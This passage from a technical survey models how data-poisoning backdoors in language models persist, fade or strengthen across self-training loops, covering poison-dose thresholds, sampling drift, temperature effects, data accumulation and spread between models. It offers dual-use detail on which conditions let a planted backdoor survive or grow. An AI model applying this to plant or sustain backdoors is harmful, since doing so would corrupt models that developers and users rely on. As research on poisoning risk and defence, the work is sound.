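Clean data could not rescue a dose that was too small. With 100,000 clean number lists, the rate of German answers to Michael was as follows, taking the highest point that each run reached during training and averaging over three runs:

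| Poisoned lists | German answers |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 21.3% |
| 650 | 40.7% |
| 1,500 | 78.0% |
| 5,000 | 86.7% |

The minimum was higher for Gemma-3-4b-it. When trained on 30,000 lists, it never answered in German with 750 poisoned lists, but did so 4.7% of the time with 1,500 and 42.7% with 3,000. The bird names also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. Gemma's persona rate was 77.3% with 600 poisoned examples and 7.7% with 100, with the same total amount of data and training.

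When the number of poisoned lists was near the minimum needed, adding clean data could weaken the behavior. With 500 poisoned lists and 25,000 clean ones, the best rates in two runs were 10% and 24%. With 200,000 clean lists, they were 0% and 2%. Clarke and colleagues point to how few poisoned lists each batch contains. When 500 poisoned lists are spread over 100,000 clean ones, a batch of 16, 32 or 64 usually contains none, and in those runs the student never learned the behavior. With batches of 256, which held slightly more than one poisoned list on average, the behavior reached 24% in two of three runs. However, with 1,500 poisoned lists the behavior survived even among 400,000 clean ones, where the average batch held only about half a poisoned list.

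The regression model doesn't reproduce the sharp cutoff between 400 and 500 because it has no batches and its ceiling falls gradually as the poison shrinks. Apart from the digit classifier, the experiments only fine-tuned two small language models, almost always through LoRA adapters, and did not test pretraining.

### From the curve to a loop

A dose-response curve describes what one training run does with a given amount of poison. In a self-training loop, each model also determines the dose for the next one:

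$$k_t = N \times f \times s_t$$

$N$ is the number of examples in the dataset, $f$ is the trigger frequency and $s_t$ is the current attack success rate. The next model's success rate is the value of the dose-response curve at $k_t$. Repeating the two steps gives how the backdoor's success rate changes over many generations.

The following illustration uses an invented curve. Each dataset has 100,000 examples, and $k$ poisoned examples produce a success rate of

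$$\frac{k^4}{k^4 + 50^4}$$

A dose of 25 gives about 6%, 50 gives 50% and 100 gives 94%.

With a trigger frequency of 0.1%, 100 examples in each dataset contain the trigger. If the backdoor starts at a success rate of 90%, 90 of those examples have poisoned answers, and according to the curve, training on them produces a success rate of 91%. The rate rises to about 92% in the next round and stays there. With a trigger frequency of 0.05%, only 50 examples contain the trigger. The same backdoor then produces 45 poisoned answers, and the model trained on them has a success rate of about 40%. That model produces 20 poisoned answers, and the next model's success rate is 2%.

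| Generation | 0.1%, starting at 90% | 0.1%, starting at 55% | 0.1%, starting at 45% | 0.05%, starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 59% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 92% | 67% | 28% | 2% |
| 3 | 92% | 76% | 9% | 0% |
| 4 | 92% | 84% | 0% | 0% |

At a trigger frequency of 0.1%, the loop has fixed points at success rates of 0%, 50% and about 92%. The 50% point is unstable, so a backdoor that starts slightly above it climbs toward 92%, while one that starts slightly below it falls toward 0%. The distance from the fixed point roughly doubles each generation near 50% and shrinks by about two-thirds each generation near 92%. At a trigger frequency of 0.05%, the only fixed point is 0%, because even a backdoor that always worked would produce only 50 poisoned answers, and training on those would give a success rate of 50%.

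The change from persistence to loss is abrupt. With $T = N \times f$ triggered examples per generation, any fixed point above zero has to satisfy

$$s^3(1-s) = \left(\frac{50}{T}\right)^4$$

The left side reaches its maximum, 27/256, at $s = 0.75$. So a lasting backdoor requires at least 88 triggered examples in each generation, a trigger frequency of about 0.088%. The backdoor can settle at around 75% just above that frequency, but eventually disappears just below it. It doesn't settle at 20% or 40% at any frequency.

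The loss can take many generations to show. At a trigger frequency of 0.085%, a backdoor that starts at 90% is still above 70% after six generations and doesn't fall below 10% until the twelfth. Someone who stopped after five generations would probably conclude that it was fading slowly toward some lower level.

The steepness of the curve causes this all-or-nothing pattern. Below the threshold, losing a few poisoned examples cuts the next model's success rate by a much larger fraction, which leaves even fewer poisoned examples for the model after it. Well above the threshold, losing a few barely changes the success rate. A gentler curve such as $k/(k+50)$ has no tipping point. At 0.1%, any backdoor, weak or strong, would move toward a 50% success rate. At 0.05%, one that started at 90% would fade gradually, to 47%, then 32%, then 24%.

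Whether the backdoor survives the loop depends on the number of triggered examples, so dataset size matters as much as trigger frequency. At a frequency of 0.05%, doubling the dataset to 200,000 examples brings the number of triggered examples back to 100, and the backdoor persists. Adding more of the same synthetic data would therefore not dilute the backdoor.

### What the illustration assumes

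The curve applies across generations only if each one starts from the same clean model. If a model inherited part of the backdoor through its weights, the curve would underestimate the backdoor's strength. The trigger also has to appear equally often in every generation, which is roughly true when the prompts keep coming from the same outside source.

The calculation also assumes that each triggered prompt has the same independent chance of getting a poisoned answer, and that each poisoned answer has the same effect on the next model. Fifty nearly identical answers could easily have less effect than fifty varied ones. The calculation uses average counts, but with so few poisoned examples, chance alone could push a backdoor across the tipping point.

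The exact numbers depend heavily on the invented curve. With the curve that Souly and colleagues fitted to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the tipping point drops to about 38 triggered examples. At a trigger frequency of 0.05%, the backdoor that died out under the invented curve would instead hold steady at about 84%.

The invented curve counts only poisoned answers, which is the assumption most favorable to the backdoor. It turns a success rate of 90% into 91%, although a model that copied its data faithfully would stay at 90%. One simple way to account for triggered examples with normal answers is to multiply the curve by the share of triggered examples that have poisoned answers. At a trigger frequency of 0.1%, the success rate then falls from 90% to 82%, 72%, 59%, 39% and 10%, and the backdoor is gone by the sixth generation. Whether a backdoor lasts may therefore depend on whether each model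 follows the rule more consistently than its training examples do. The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues can't settle this, because every triggered request in their training data had a harmful answer.

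## Rare patterns when a model trains only on its own samples

The illustration above used average counts, so a dataset expected to contain 45 poisoned answers contained exactly 45. Real datasets are random samples, so one might contain 38 or 52. When the expected number is one, a dataset will often contain none by chance.

### The arithmetic of drift

The simplest model of replacement leaves out everything except sampling. Each example is an independent draw, and each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly. If $K_t$ of the $n$ examples in generation $t$ contain a pattern, the next count is

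$$K_{t+1} \sim \text{Binomial}\left(n, \frac{K_t}{n}\right)$$

Population geneticists call this the Wright–Fisher model and use it for gene variants that neither help nor harm. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, noted that the same basic idea applies to language models trained on their own text, with words in place of gene variants. Riis shows that the match is exact for a model that stores only word frequencies and whose whole training corpus is replaced each round.

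The expected count stays the same across generations, but the actual count varies randomly. If a pattern has frequency $p$, the next dataset of $n$ samples contains no copy of it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a pattern with a single copy in a large dataset, that is about 37%. Once the count reaches zero, it stays there unless the model uses smoothing, which reserves a little probability for patterns absent from the training data. A pattern that starts with $k$ copies eventually either fills the whole dataset, with probability $k/n$, or disappears. A rare pattern is therefore almost certain to disappear eventually, and the practical issue is how long that takes.

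Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out the speed. When a pattern is rare, each copy leaves a random number of copies in the next dataset, one on average, almost independently of the others. (This is the Poisson approximation.) The descendants of a single copy have all disappeared by generation $t$ with probability $e^{-g_t}$, where

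$$g_1 = 1, \qquad g_{t+1} = 1 - e^{-g_t}$$

A pattern that starts with $k$ copies disappears by generation $t$ only if all $k$ lines of descent die out, which has probability $e^{-k g_t}$. By the tenth generation, $g_t$ has fallen to about 0.172, so the probability that the pattern has disappeared is $e^{-0.172} \approx 0.84$ if it started with one copy and $e^{-0.861} \approx 0.42$ if it started with five.

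| Copies at the start | Chance of loss by generation 1 | By generation 10 | By generation 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 42% | 91% |
| 20 | almost zero | 3% | 68% |
| 100 | almost zero | almost zero | 14% |

The average number of copies can stay constant despite the high loss rates because the patterns that survive become more common. A pattern that starts with one copy survives ten generations in only 16% of loops, but in those loops it then has about six copies on average.

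Here too, the number of copies matters more than the percentage. A phrase found in 0.001% of examples appears once in a dataset of 100,000 and 100 times in a dataset of 10 million. After ten generations, it has probably disappeared from the smaller dataset but almost certainly remains in the larger one. A pattern found in 1% of a 500-example dataset is a thousand times more common, but it has only five copies and a 42% chance of disappearing over the same ten generations.

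The time to forget a pattern grows roughly in proportion to its starting count. A pattern that starts with five copies is more likely than not to be lost by generation 13, while one that starts with 100 copies takes nearly 290 generations to reach that point. Suresh and colleagues conclude that models close to this ideal could go through very many generations before forgetting fairly common words and phrases.

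Many words in real text occur only once or twice, so a model trained repeatedly on its own samples can quickly lose much of its vocabulary while keeping the common words. Riis tested this on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin with a trigram model, which picks each word according to the two before it. After 12 full replacements, between 41% and 47% of the original words remained, but only 17% to 21% of the original three-word sequences. If the last two words never appeared together in its training text, a trigram model uses the last word alone, so a phrase can disappear while all its words survive. A trigger made of several ordinary words would be vulnerable in the same way.

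One of Riis's pilot experiments comes closer to data poisoning. He planted unusual spellings in the Austen corpus at a rate of 0.5% and ran the same kind of loop. After the first generation, the number of variant spellings in use declined and the standard spellings became more common, but rare words from the original text also disappeared. The planted spellings had no trigger, though, so the model had no conditional rule to learn.

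Producing more data each round can also limit drift. Xu, He and Cheng (2025) prove in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* that, for a broad class of simple statistical models, training with a fixed sample size steadily loses information about the original data, while a sample that grows faster than linearly from round to round can prevent this. If training also introduces a systematic bias, the sample has to grow faster still. If each dataset were twice the size of the last, a rare pattern's expected count would double each round, so a pattern that began with one copy would have only about a 20% chance of ever dying out.

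### Triggers and answers drift separately

The table applies most directly to a trigger in a loop where the model writes its own prompts. Even there, it overstates a backdoor's chance of survival, because it counts a pattern as surviving while a single copy remains, and models usually need more than a handful of examples to learn the behavior. A count that starts at 100 has a standard deviation of about 32 after ten generations, which is a serious threat to a backdoor that needs 90 examples but little threat to one that needs 20.

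When the prompts come from outside, the number of triggers still varies by chance, but it doesn't depend on the previous generation's number. Suppose that a backdoor always works, that one triggered example is enough to teach it, and that every generation restarts from a clean model. If the prompts contain one trigger on average, the backdoor has a 99% chance of disappearing within ten generations, because at least one generation will probably have no triggers. The chance is lower for a self-written trigger, at 84%, because a chance increase in one generation can carry over to the next. With five triggers on average, the chance of loss is about 7% for outside prompts and 42% for self-written ones, because the average number of outside triggers doesn't fall after a generation that happens to have few.

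The model's answers to triggered prompts can drift even if the number of those prompts never changes. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how a model chooses the next word after one fixed context, the closest match to a trigger in this literature. Each generation draws $n$ samples for that context, and the next model copies their frequencies. Eventually only one word remains, and each word's chance of being the one left equals its initial share.

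If we treat the trigger as the context and the whole answer as a single choice, a backdoor with a 90% success rate has a 90% chance of ending at 100% and a 10% chance of ending at zero. Pure resampling is therefore much more likely to make a strong backdoor fully reliable than to erase it. A backdoor that works 30% of the time has only a 30% chance of surviving.

Reaching 0% or 100% usually takes many generations. Seddik and colleagues prove that the expected number is at least of order $n$ and at most of order $n^2$, and in their simulations it stays close to order $n$. For the 90% backdoor with 100 triggered examples per generation, their bounds are 37 and about 1,780 generations, and a standard approximation from population genetics gives about 65. After ten generations, the success rate would typically have moved up or down by about nine percentage points, or by about three with 1,000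 triggered examples per generation. With only five, the backdoor would reach 0% or 100% within two to five generations on average.

Drift explains little of the loss researchers have measured in single rounds. Even with only 50 triggered answers, random sampling would typically move an 85% success rate by about five points. The rate fell by at least 28 points when Fu and colleagues trained a student on written answers. Most of that fall must come from how the student learned, which the Wright–Fisher model leaves out.

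These equations cover only the collapse caused by finite sampling, and Riis does not claim that transformers, the networks behind current language models, literally follow them. Neural language models also give every token some probability, however small, so a vanished trigger word could in principle come back. But if each generation restarts from a clean model, the word's link to the poisoned answer would not come back with it.

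### Temperature and truncation

Developers often don't sample from a model's probabilities as they stand. The most common adjustment is temperature. In a form equivalent to the one in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), temperature $\tau$ changes the probability $P(x)$ of a token $x$ to

$$Q_\tau(x) = \frac{P(x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{x'} P(x')^{1/\tau}}$$

Truncation, another adjustment, removes unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95%. These are ordinary settings. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) described top-k sampling with a temperature of 0.7 as common practice and found that it produced repetitive output.

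If the model writes its own prompts, these settings can make a rare trigger rarer or remove it. Suppose every prompt begins with either the trigger, with probability 0.1%, or one other word. A million prompts sampled at temperature 1 would contain about 1,000 triggers. At 0.7 they would contain about 52, and if the next model copied that frequency and sampled at 0.7 again, its million prompts would probably contain one or none. The fall is smaller when the remaining probability is spread over many words. Nucleus sampling at 95% would remove the trigger at once. Unlike drift, truncation can do this however large the dataset is.

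Once the trigger is in the prompt, a low temperature favors the likelier answer, and repeated rounds compound the effect. If each model copies its data faithfully and samples at 0.7, a 70–30 split between two single-token answers changes as follows:

| Generation | Stronger answer | Weaker answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 77% | 23% |
| 2 | 85% | 15% |
| 3 | 92% | 8% |
| 4 | 97% | 3% |
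| 5 | 99% | 1% |

The fixed points are 0%, 50% and 100%, and the one at 50% is unstable. However, a poisoned answer can grow without a majority if the normal answers are divided. Suppose a backdoored model opens its reply to a triggered prompt with the same refusal 30% of the time, and with each of seven ordinary openings 10% of the time. At temperature 0.7, the refusal's share rises to 41%. Many poisoned behaviors are this uniform because the attacker taught a single fixed response, while helpful answers can begin in many ways.

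The two-answer formula matches some measurements well. *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) gave models the beginnings of grammatically ambiguous sentences and checked which reading their continuations fitted. Lowering the temperature to 0.9 reduced the less common reading from 27% to 24% in one set of results and from 19% to 18% in another. The formula gives 25% and 17%.

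Sharper sampling settings can eliminate even a fairly common behavior. In a constructed example from *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024), a model writing in English had a more than 16% chance of choosing a Chinese word next. Lowering either the temperature from 1 to 0.5 or the nucleus sampling threshold from 75% to 70% reduced that chance to zero. A weak backdoor that switches the model's language could disappear from the synthetic data in the same way.

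Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tracked the effect of these settings over repeated training. They fine-tuned two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on Wikipedia articles. In each later generation, they had the latest model continue 256-token passages of human text, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the continuations. The human passages stayed the same, so the sampling settings could affect only the continuations. The table gives diversity scores for the first and last of ten models. The score falls as text becomes more repetitive, and human text scored 88.8.

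| Sampling method | GPT-2 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 94.9 → 99.8 | 90.8 → 91.6 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 87.8 → 25.1 | 83.0 → 24.4 |
| Top-k, 50 tokens | 84.6 → 70.2 | 82.6 → 57.4 |
| Nucleus, 95% | 92.3 → 86.7 | 87.4 → 47.4 |

A temperature of 0.9 is a mild setting. By the formula, it would raise an answer's probability from 70% to only 72% in one round, but to about 90% after nine. The steep fall in diversity suggests that small distortions compound in real language models. Drayson and colleagues didn't track any particular rare phrase or planted rule, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show that a backdoor would grow.

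Plain sampling was also less neutral than the Wright–Fisher model assumes. SmolLM2 held up well, but GPT-2's text drifted far from human writing while remaining varied. Its score for resemblance to human text fell from 90.2 to 7.2. Without truncation, a model sometimes picks very unlikely tokens, and the next model trains on those mistakes. Using plain sampling to protect rare patterns may therefore cause errors to accumulate.

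Yoon and colleagues found a similar trade-off in image generators. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, on its own pictures for six rounds, restarting from the original model each time and reusing the same prompts. Of the many settings they varied, the guidance scale had the largest effect. It controls how closely a picture follows its prompt and plays a role similar to temperature. High guidance gave oversaturated pictures with repeating patterns, low guidance gave blurry ones, and a value in between slowed both kinds of damage. They model guidance as selection that cuts off part of the range of outputs. This selection moves the average of an image feature steadily in one direction, whereas drift alone would move it at random. Low temperature likewise shifts the choice between two answers steadily in one direction, so it can change a backdoor within a few generations,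 while drift would take dozens.

### A rare group that loses its most typical members

A rare pattern can keep its share of the data and still lose what made it distinctive. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) studied this in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, using training sets of only 128 examples. In each of six rounds, the training set combined a fixed number of fresh real examples with the previous model's outputs, some with added noise. The researchers ran ten small generative models on points in a plane and others on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing and accessories.

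In the picture experiments, T-shirts were the common class and bags the rare one. A separate classifier counted the bags and the "core", the pictures it scored as at least as bag-like as the median real bag. In one setting, a fifth of the real pictures were bags, 72 of the 128 training pictures in each round were fresh, and noise was added to the model's own pictures. After six rounds, the classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the core's share had fallen to 57% of its share in the real data. Without the noise, the core's share fell to 82% of its share in the real data.

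The noise changed some T-shirts enough that the classifier labeled them as bags, which raised the bag share of the recycled pictures by an average of 2.3 percentage points per round. It also made typical bags less typical and lowered the core's share by 3.7 points, a loss that counting only bags would not have shown.

A backdoor could fade unnoticed in a similar way. If the poisoned behavior is refusal, the total number of refusals in the synthetic data might hold steady while refusals after the trigger become rarer and refusals without it become more common. This is only an analogy, since the bags had no trigger and the noise was part of the experiment. But the possibility is another reason to track both the false-trigger rate and the attack success rate in every generation.

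The study's method of prediction may be more directly useful. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how likely the core was to fall below half its real share after six rounds, without running hundreds of six-round loops for every setting. They divided the problem into two parts. If a model's output frequencies are known, probability theory gives the exact chance of every possible count of rare examples in the next training set. To find out what a model does with each count, they trained many separate models for one generation and recorded their outputs. Chaining the two parts gives the forecast:

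$$R = \mu\, P_0 P_1 \cdots P_5\, h$$

Here $\mu$ gives the probability of each starting count, each $P$ gives the probabilities of moving from one count to another in a round, and $h$ gives the probability that a model trained on a given final count fails. The forecasts were fixed before the full test loops were run.

For nine of the ten small models, the forecast failure rates were off by 2.60 to 5.69 percentage points on average. The tenth, a standard version of a diffusion model called DDIM, had an average error of 16.38 points. Its outputs changed in kind over the rounds, and by the sixth round 47.4% of its points on the rare side were outliers, so models trained for a single generation predicted later ones poorly. Changing its sampling procedure cut the error to 4.91 points.

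In the four Fashion-MNIST settings with 20% bags, the average error was 3.14 points. A simpler forecast, which assumed that each model copies the proportions in its training data, was off by 10.78 points and underestimated the failure rate every time. In the setting closest to pure self-training, with only eight fresh pictures per round and no noise, the simpler forecast predicted a failure rate of 21.7%, but the observed rate was 42.2%. The Wright–Fisher model also assumes that proportions are copied, so its loss rates may be too low for real models. However, these tests used tiny datasets, one pair of classes and one share for the rare class.

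The same procedure could replace the invented dose-response curve in the backdoor illustration with measured values. A researcher would train many clean models on different numbers of triggered examples, with different shares of poisoned answers, and record the full range of success rates for each combination. The range matters because using only the average response underestimates the chance that a rare count reaches zero, as Zhang and colleagues prove. The DDIM result shows how a forecast based on these measurements could be wrong. If a model trained on fifth-generation text learns the trigger less readily than one trained on first-generation text with the same number of poisoned examples, single-generation tests will overestimate how long the backdoor lasts.

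## Loops that add fresh data or keep old data

Developers usually train a model on the previous model's outputs together with newly collected data, their old datasets, or both. Clean fresh data can weaken a backdoor, but only if some of it contains the trigger. Old data can preserve a backdoor because the poisoned examples stay in the training set.

### Mixing in fresh data

Hardt analyzes both cases for idealized language models that have unlimited data and reproduce exactly how often each token follows each context in their training set. These models learn each context separately, so the training text after one phrase doesn't affect what the model writes after another.

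Under mixing, a share $\lambda$ of the data comes from the latest model and the rest from a fresh source. To apply this to a backdoor, take the trigger as the context and the whole poisoned answer as a single outcome. Let $s_t$ be the attack success rate in generation $t$, and $s^*$ the share of poisoned answers among the fresh source's triggered examples. The next model copies the mixture:

$$s_{t+1} = \lambda s_t + (1-\lambda)s^*$$

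Subtracting $s^*$ from both sides gives

$$s_{t+1} - s^* = \lambda\,(s_t - s^*), \qquad \text{so} \qquad s_t - s^* = \lambda^t (s_0 - s^*)$$

The gap between the model and the fresh source therefore shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$ each generation. If the fresh answers are all clean, $s^*$ is zero, and a half-synthetic mixture halves the success rate each generation. A backdoor that starts with a 90% success rate then falls to about 3% after five generations.

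Fresh data can remove the backdoor even if its share shrinks over time. Hardt proves that the gap closes if the fresh shares, added up over all rounds, grow without limit, or if one round is entirely fresh. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are enough, but with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which never add up to more than 1, a backdoor that starts at 90% levels off at about 26%.

### Keeping the old data

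Under accumulation, let $N_t$ be the size of the whole pool of data in generation $t$, and let each round add $g$ generated units and $r$ fresh ones. The current model has already copied the pool, so its answers contain the same share of poison as the pool does. Adding them leaves that share unchanged, and only the fresh data can move it:

$$s_{t+1} = \frac{(N_t + g)\,s_t + r\,s^*}{N_t + g + r}$$

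With clean fresh data, this becomes

$$s_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{r}{N_{t+1}}\right)s_t$$

For example, the pool might start with one unit of triggered examples, 90% of them poisoned, and gain one generated unit and one fresh, clean unit each round. After the first round, two of the three units are 90% poisoned and the third is clean, so the success rate is 60%. The second round adds one unit that is 60% poisoned and another clean one, and the rate falls to 48%.

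| Generation | Mixing, half fresh | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 60% |
| 2 | 23% | 48% |
| 3 | 11% | 41% |
| 4 | 6% | 37% |
| 5 | 3% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 24% |
| 100 | almost zero | 8% |

Both loops receive equal amounts of fresh and generated data, but in the second one each fresh batch is a smaller part of the pool than the batch before it. Hardt shows that the gap then shrinks only in proportion to

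$$t^{-r/(r+g)}$$

The exponent here is 1/2, so the number of rounds roughly quadruples each time the success rate halves. Mixing brings the backdoor's success rate below 1% in the seventh round, while accumulation takes more than 6,000 rounds. With nine generated units for every fresh one, the exponent would be 1/10, and each halving would take about a thousand times as many rounds.

Some of this persistence comes from the original poisoned examples, which never leave the pool. If the loop added only fresh data, the pool would hold one poisoned unit and five clean ones after five rounds, and the success rate would be 15%. The generated data raises it to 33%, because every generation adds new poisoned answers to the pool.

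The formula assumes that the amounts of generated and fresh data stay constant. If the generated data started at one unit and doubled every round while the fresh data stayed at one unit, the backdoor would level off at about 41%.

### Fresh data that never contains the trigger

These calculations assume that the fresh data includes triggered prompts with normal answers. Hardt's general condition for mixing is that every relevant context remains in the data. For accumulation, real and synthetic batches must contain the contexts in the same proportions. A backdoor can easily break the accumulation condition, because a trigger that an attacker invented may never occur in newly collected text.

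Hardt does not discuss backdoors, but the same context-by-context argument implies that the overall synthetic share is the wrong number to use. The relevant share is the one among examples that contain the trigger:

$$\lambda_{\text{trigger}} = \frac{\text{synthetic triggered examples}}{\text{synthetic triggered examples} + \text{fresh triggered examples}}$$

In a dataset of 50,000 synthetic and 50,000 fresh examples, with 50 triggers in the synthetic half each round, a clean fresh source would have these effects on a 90% backdoor:

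| Triggers in the fresh half | $\lambda_{\text{trigger}}$ | Success rate after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 3% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 56% |
| 0 | 1 | 90% |

In the last row, the poisoned behavior does not decay, and more clean data of the same kind would not change that. This fits the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, in which the amount of clean text made little difference to whether 250 poisoned documents installed a backdoor. The argument leaves out the fact that real models generalize between similar contexts. The experiments in which clean data sharpened a trigger suggest that this generalization could reinforce the poisoned behavior as well as weaken it.

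Fresh data should therefore work best against triggers that people use anyway. New data will contain many normal responses to a trigger such as the current year or a popular topic, but probably none to a random string.

Fresh data without the trigger can still remove a backdoor if it replaces synthetic data. In the earlier illustration with an invented dose-response curve, a strong backdoor survived with 100 triggers per generation but died out with 50. Replacing half of the synthetic data with trigger-free fresh data would therefore remove the backdoor, but adding the same fresh data without removing any synthetic data would not. A developer who doesn't know the trigger gains more from cutting synthetic data than from collecting more clean data.

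### A poisoned source

If the fresh source is itself poisoned, the loop settles at that source's poisoning rate among triggered examples, wherever it started. Suppose an attacker keeps publishing poisoned text, so that 80% of the triggered examples in each fresh batch have poisoned answers. With $\lambda_{\text{trigger}}$ at 0.5, a clean model would reach 40% after one round, 60% after two and 70% after three, then keep approaching 80%. A backdoor that started at 90% would fall toward 80%. The poisoned pages could be a tiny part of the fresh data, as long as they supplied most of its triggered examples.

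Some loops use "real data" that isn't fresh at all. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, study loops that put the same original dataset back into every generation's training set. They prove that a constant share $\alpha$ of this data keeps the model's error under control. The part of their bound that comes from drifting away from the original data is proportional to

$$\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^i}{\alpha}$$

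after $i$ generations. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, this factor approaches $i$, so it is close to 100 after 100 generations. With $\alpha$ at 10%, it never exceeds 10.

Their theorem does not cover poisoning, but the mixing formula still applies. A poisoned original dataset acts as a poisoned source in every round, so $s^*$ equals the backdoor's starting level. The data that prevents collapse therefore also preserves the backdoor.

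### Replacement, accumulation and fixed-size subsets

Experiments on model collapse support keeping old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They trained a new model from scratch for each later generation. Error on held-out stories rose when each new synthetic dataset replaced the previous one, but stayed level or fell when the team added the new data to the old. Dataset size did not explain the difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the team replaced the old data with synthetic datasets as large as the accumulated pool.

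Even with accumulation, error rose in models that generated pictures of faces, though much more slowly than under replacement. Later models still varied broad features such as gender, but they no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. Models can therefore lose less common patterns even when their average error rises only modestly.

The mathematics behind the result is simple in a linear model. Under replacement, every round adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. Under accumulation, the $i$-th round adds an amount proportional to $1/i^2$, and these amounts have a finite sum:

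$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) reports the same ratio in simulations over 100 generations. The variance of the estimates grew linearly when each round discarded the old data, and settled near 1.64 times its first-generation value when each round kept them. When each model trained on a random fixed-size subset of the pool, the variance also seemed to level off, but at a higher value.

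Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, compared these three ways of using data in more settings. In one of them, they fitted a normal distribution to some data, drew new samples from it, and repeated the process. The variance shrinks to zero under replacement. Under accumulation, they prove that its expected value approaches

$$\sigma_0^2 \cdot \frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}$$

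where $\sigma_0^2$ is the original variance and $n$ is the number of samples per round. Even with only ten samples per round, about 84% of the variance survives indefinitely, and with 100 samples about 98% does.

They also fine-tuned three sizes of Gemma 2, an open Google model, on a set of instructions and answers. The models collapsed when about 12,500 synthetic examples replaced the old data each round, but not when the data accumulated. Training on a growing pool takes more computing power each round, so the team also tested fixed-size random subsets of the pool in five settings, including pretraining on TinyStories. The error was higher than with the full pool but lower than with replacement, and it usually levelled off.

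A further test compared the effects of the number of real examples and their share of the data. Both significantly affected Gemma's error, but the number alone explained 59% of the variation, compared with 34% for the share. Adding about 1,000 synthetic examples helped slightly when there were 1,024 real examples or fewer, but synthetic data almost always did harm when there were more.

These experiments involved no backdoor and added no new real data after the first round. In Hardt's formula that means $r = 0$, so with perfect learning a backdoor would stay at its starting level. Keeping all the old data also means that chance cannot remove a pattern from the pool. If each generation trains on a fixed-size subset of that pool, a pattern can be missing from one generation's data and return in a later draw. A developer who tested a single generation and found no backdoor therefore could not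 assume that it had disappeared.

The effect could be large if how well a model learns a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples, as the dose-response experiments suggest. The table below uses the same invented curve as before, with 50 triggered prompts per round, a backdoor that starts at 90%, and a clean restart each time. Each fixed-size subset contains 50 triggered examples drawn from all the synthetic data so far.

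| Generation | Replacement | Fixed-size subset | Accumulation | Accumulation, adjusted for normal answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 36% |
| 2 | 2% | 15% | 74% | 45% |
| 3 | 0% | 5% | 94% | 51% |
| 4 | 0% | 2% | 99% | 53% |

Under accumulation, the second generation trains on the 45 poisoned answers used for the first plus 20 new ones, which is enough for the backdoor to grow. The last column adjusts, as before, for triggered examples with normal answers. With that adjustment, the success rate still climbs toward 55% under accumulation, but under replacement it would fall below 1% in the second generation. The percentages depend on an invented curve, but the mechanism requires only that a model need some minimum number of poisoned examples and that the pool keep collecting them.

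### Models that train on one another

Synthetic data on the web comes from many models, so a backdoor could spread from one developer's loop to another's. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, analyze networks in which each model trains on its own real data and on other models' outputs. If every model matches its training data and the network stabilizes, the average features of each model's output become a weighted average of all the real-data sources.

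The same averaging can be applied to a backdoor. Suppose that models A and B each take half of their triggered examples from their own real data and half from the other's outputs. A's source gives poisoned answers 90% of the time and B's source never does. At the fixed point,

$$s_A = \frac{0.9 + s_B}{2}, \qquad s_B = \frac{0 + s_A}{2}$$

which gives 60% for A and 30% for B. B has a backdoor even though its own data is clean, and A's is weaker than it would be in isolation. With ten such models that draw equally on everyone's outputs, including their own, a single poisoned source would leave its own model at 49.5% and the other nine at 4.5%.

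Clean real data doesn't protect B if it never contains the trigger, because all of B's triggered examples then come from A. In that case, $s_B = s_A$ and both models end at 90%.

A network may also fail to settle. Wei and colleagues give each model an amplification factor, which measures how strongly its training responds to a small change in the synthetic data it receives. They prove that a fixed point is stable if these factors, combined with the links between models, don't magnify small changes overall. This requires the product of the factors and link weights around every closed path to be below 1, so a single strongly amplifying path is enough to void the guarantee. The invented dose-response curve has an amplification of about two near its tipping point. A backdoor at that level in one model could therefore raise or lower the backdoor's level in others, although the theorem assumes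 smoother learning than such a curve describes.

They tested the theory with four image generators on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, carrying the weights over between rounds. A larger share of synthetic data lowered image quality in all four networks they compared. When the models had different real data, denser links between them generally made their outputs more alike. They did not introduce any poisoning.

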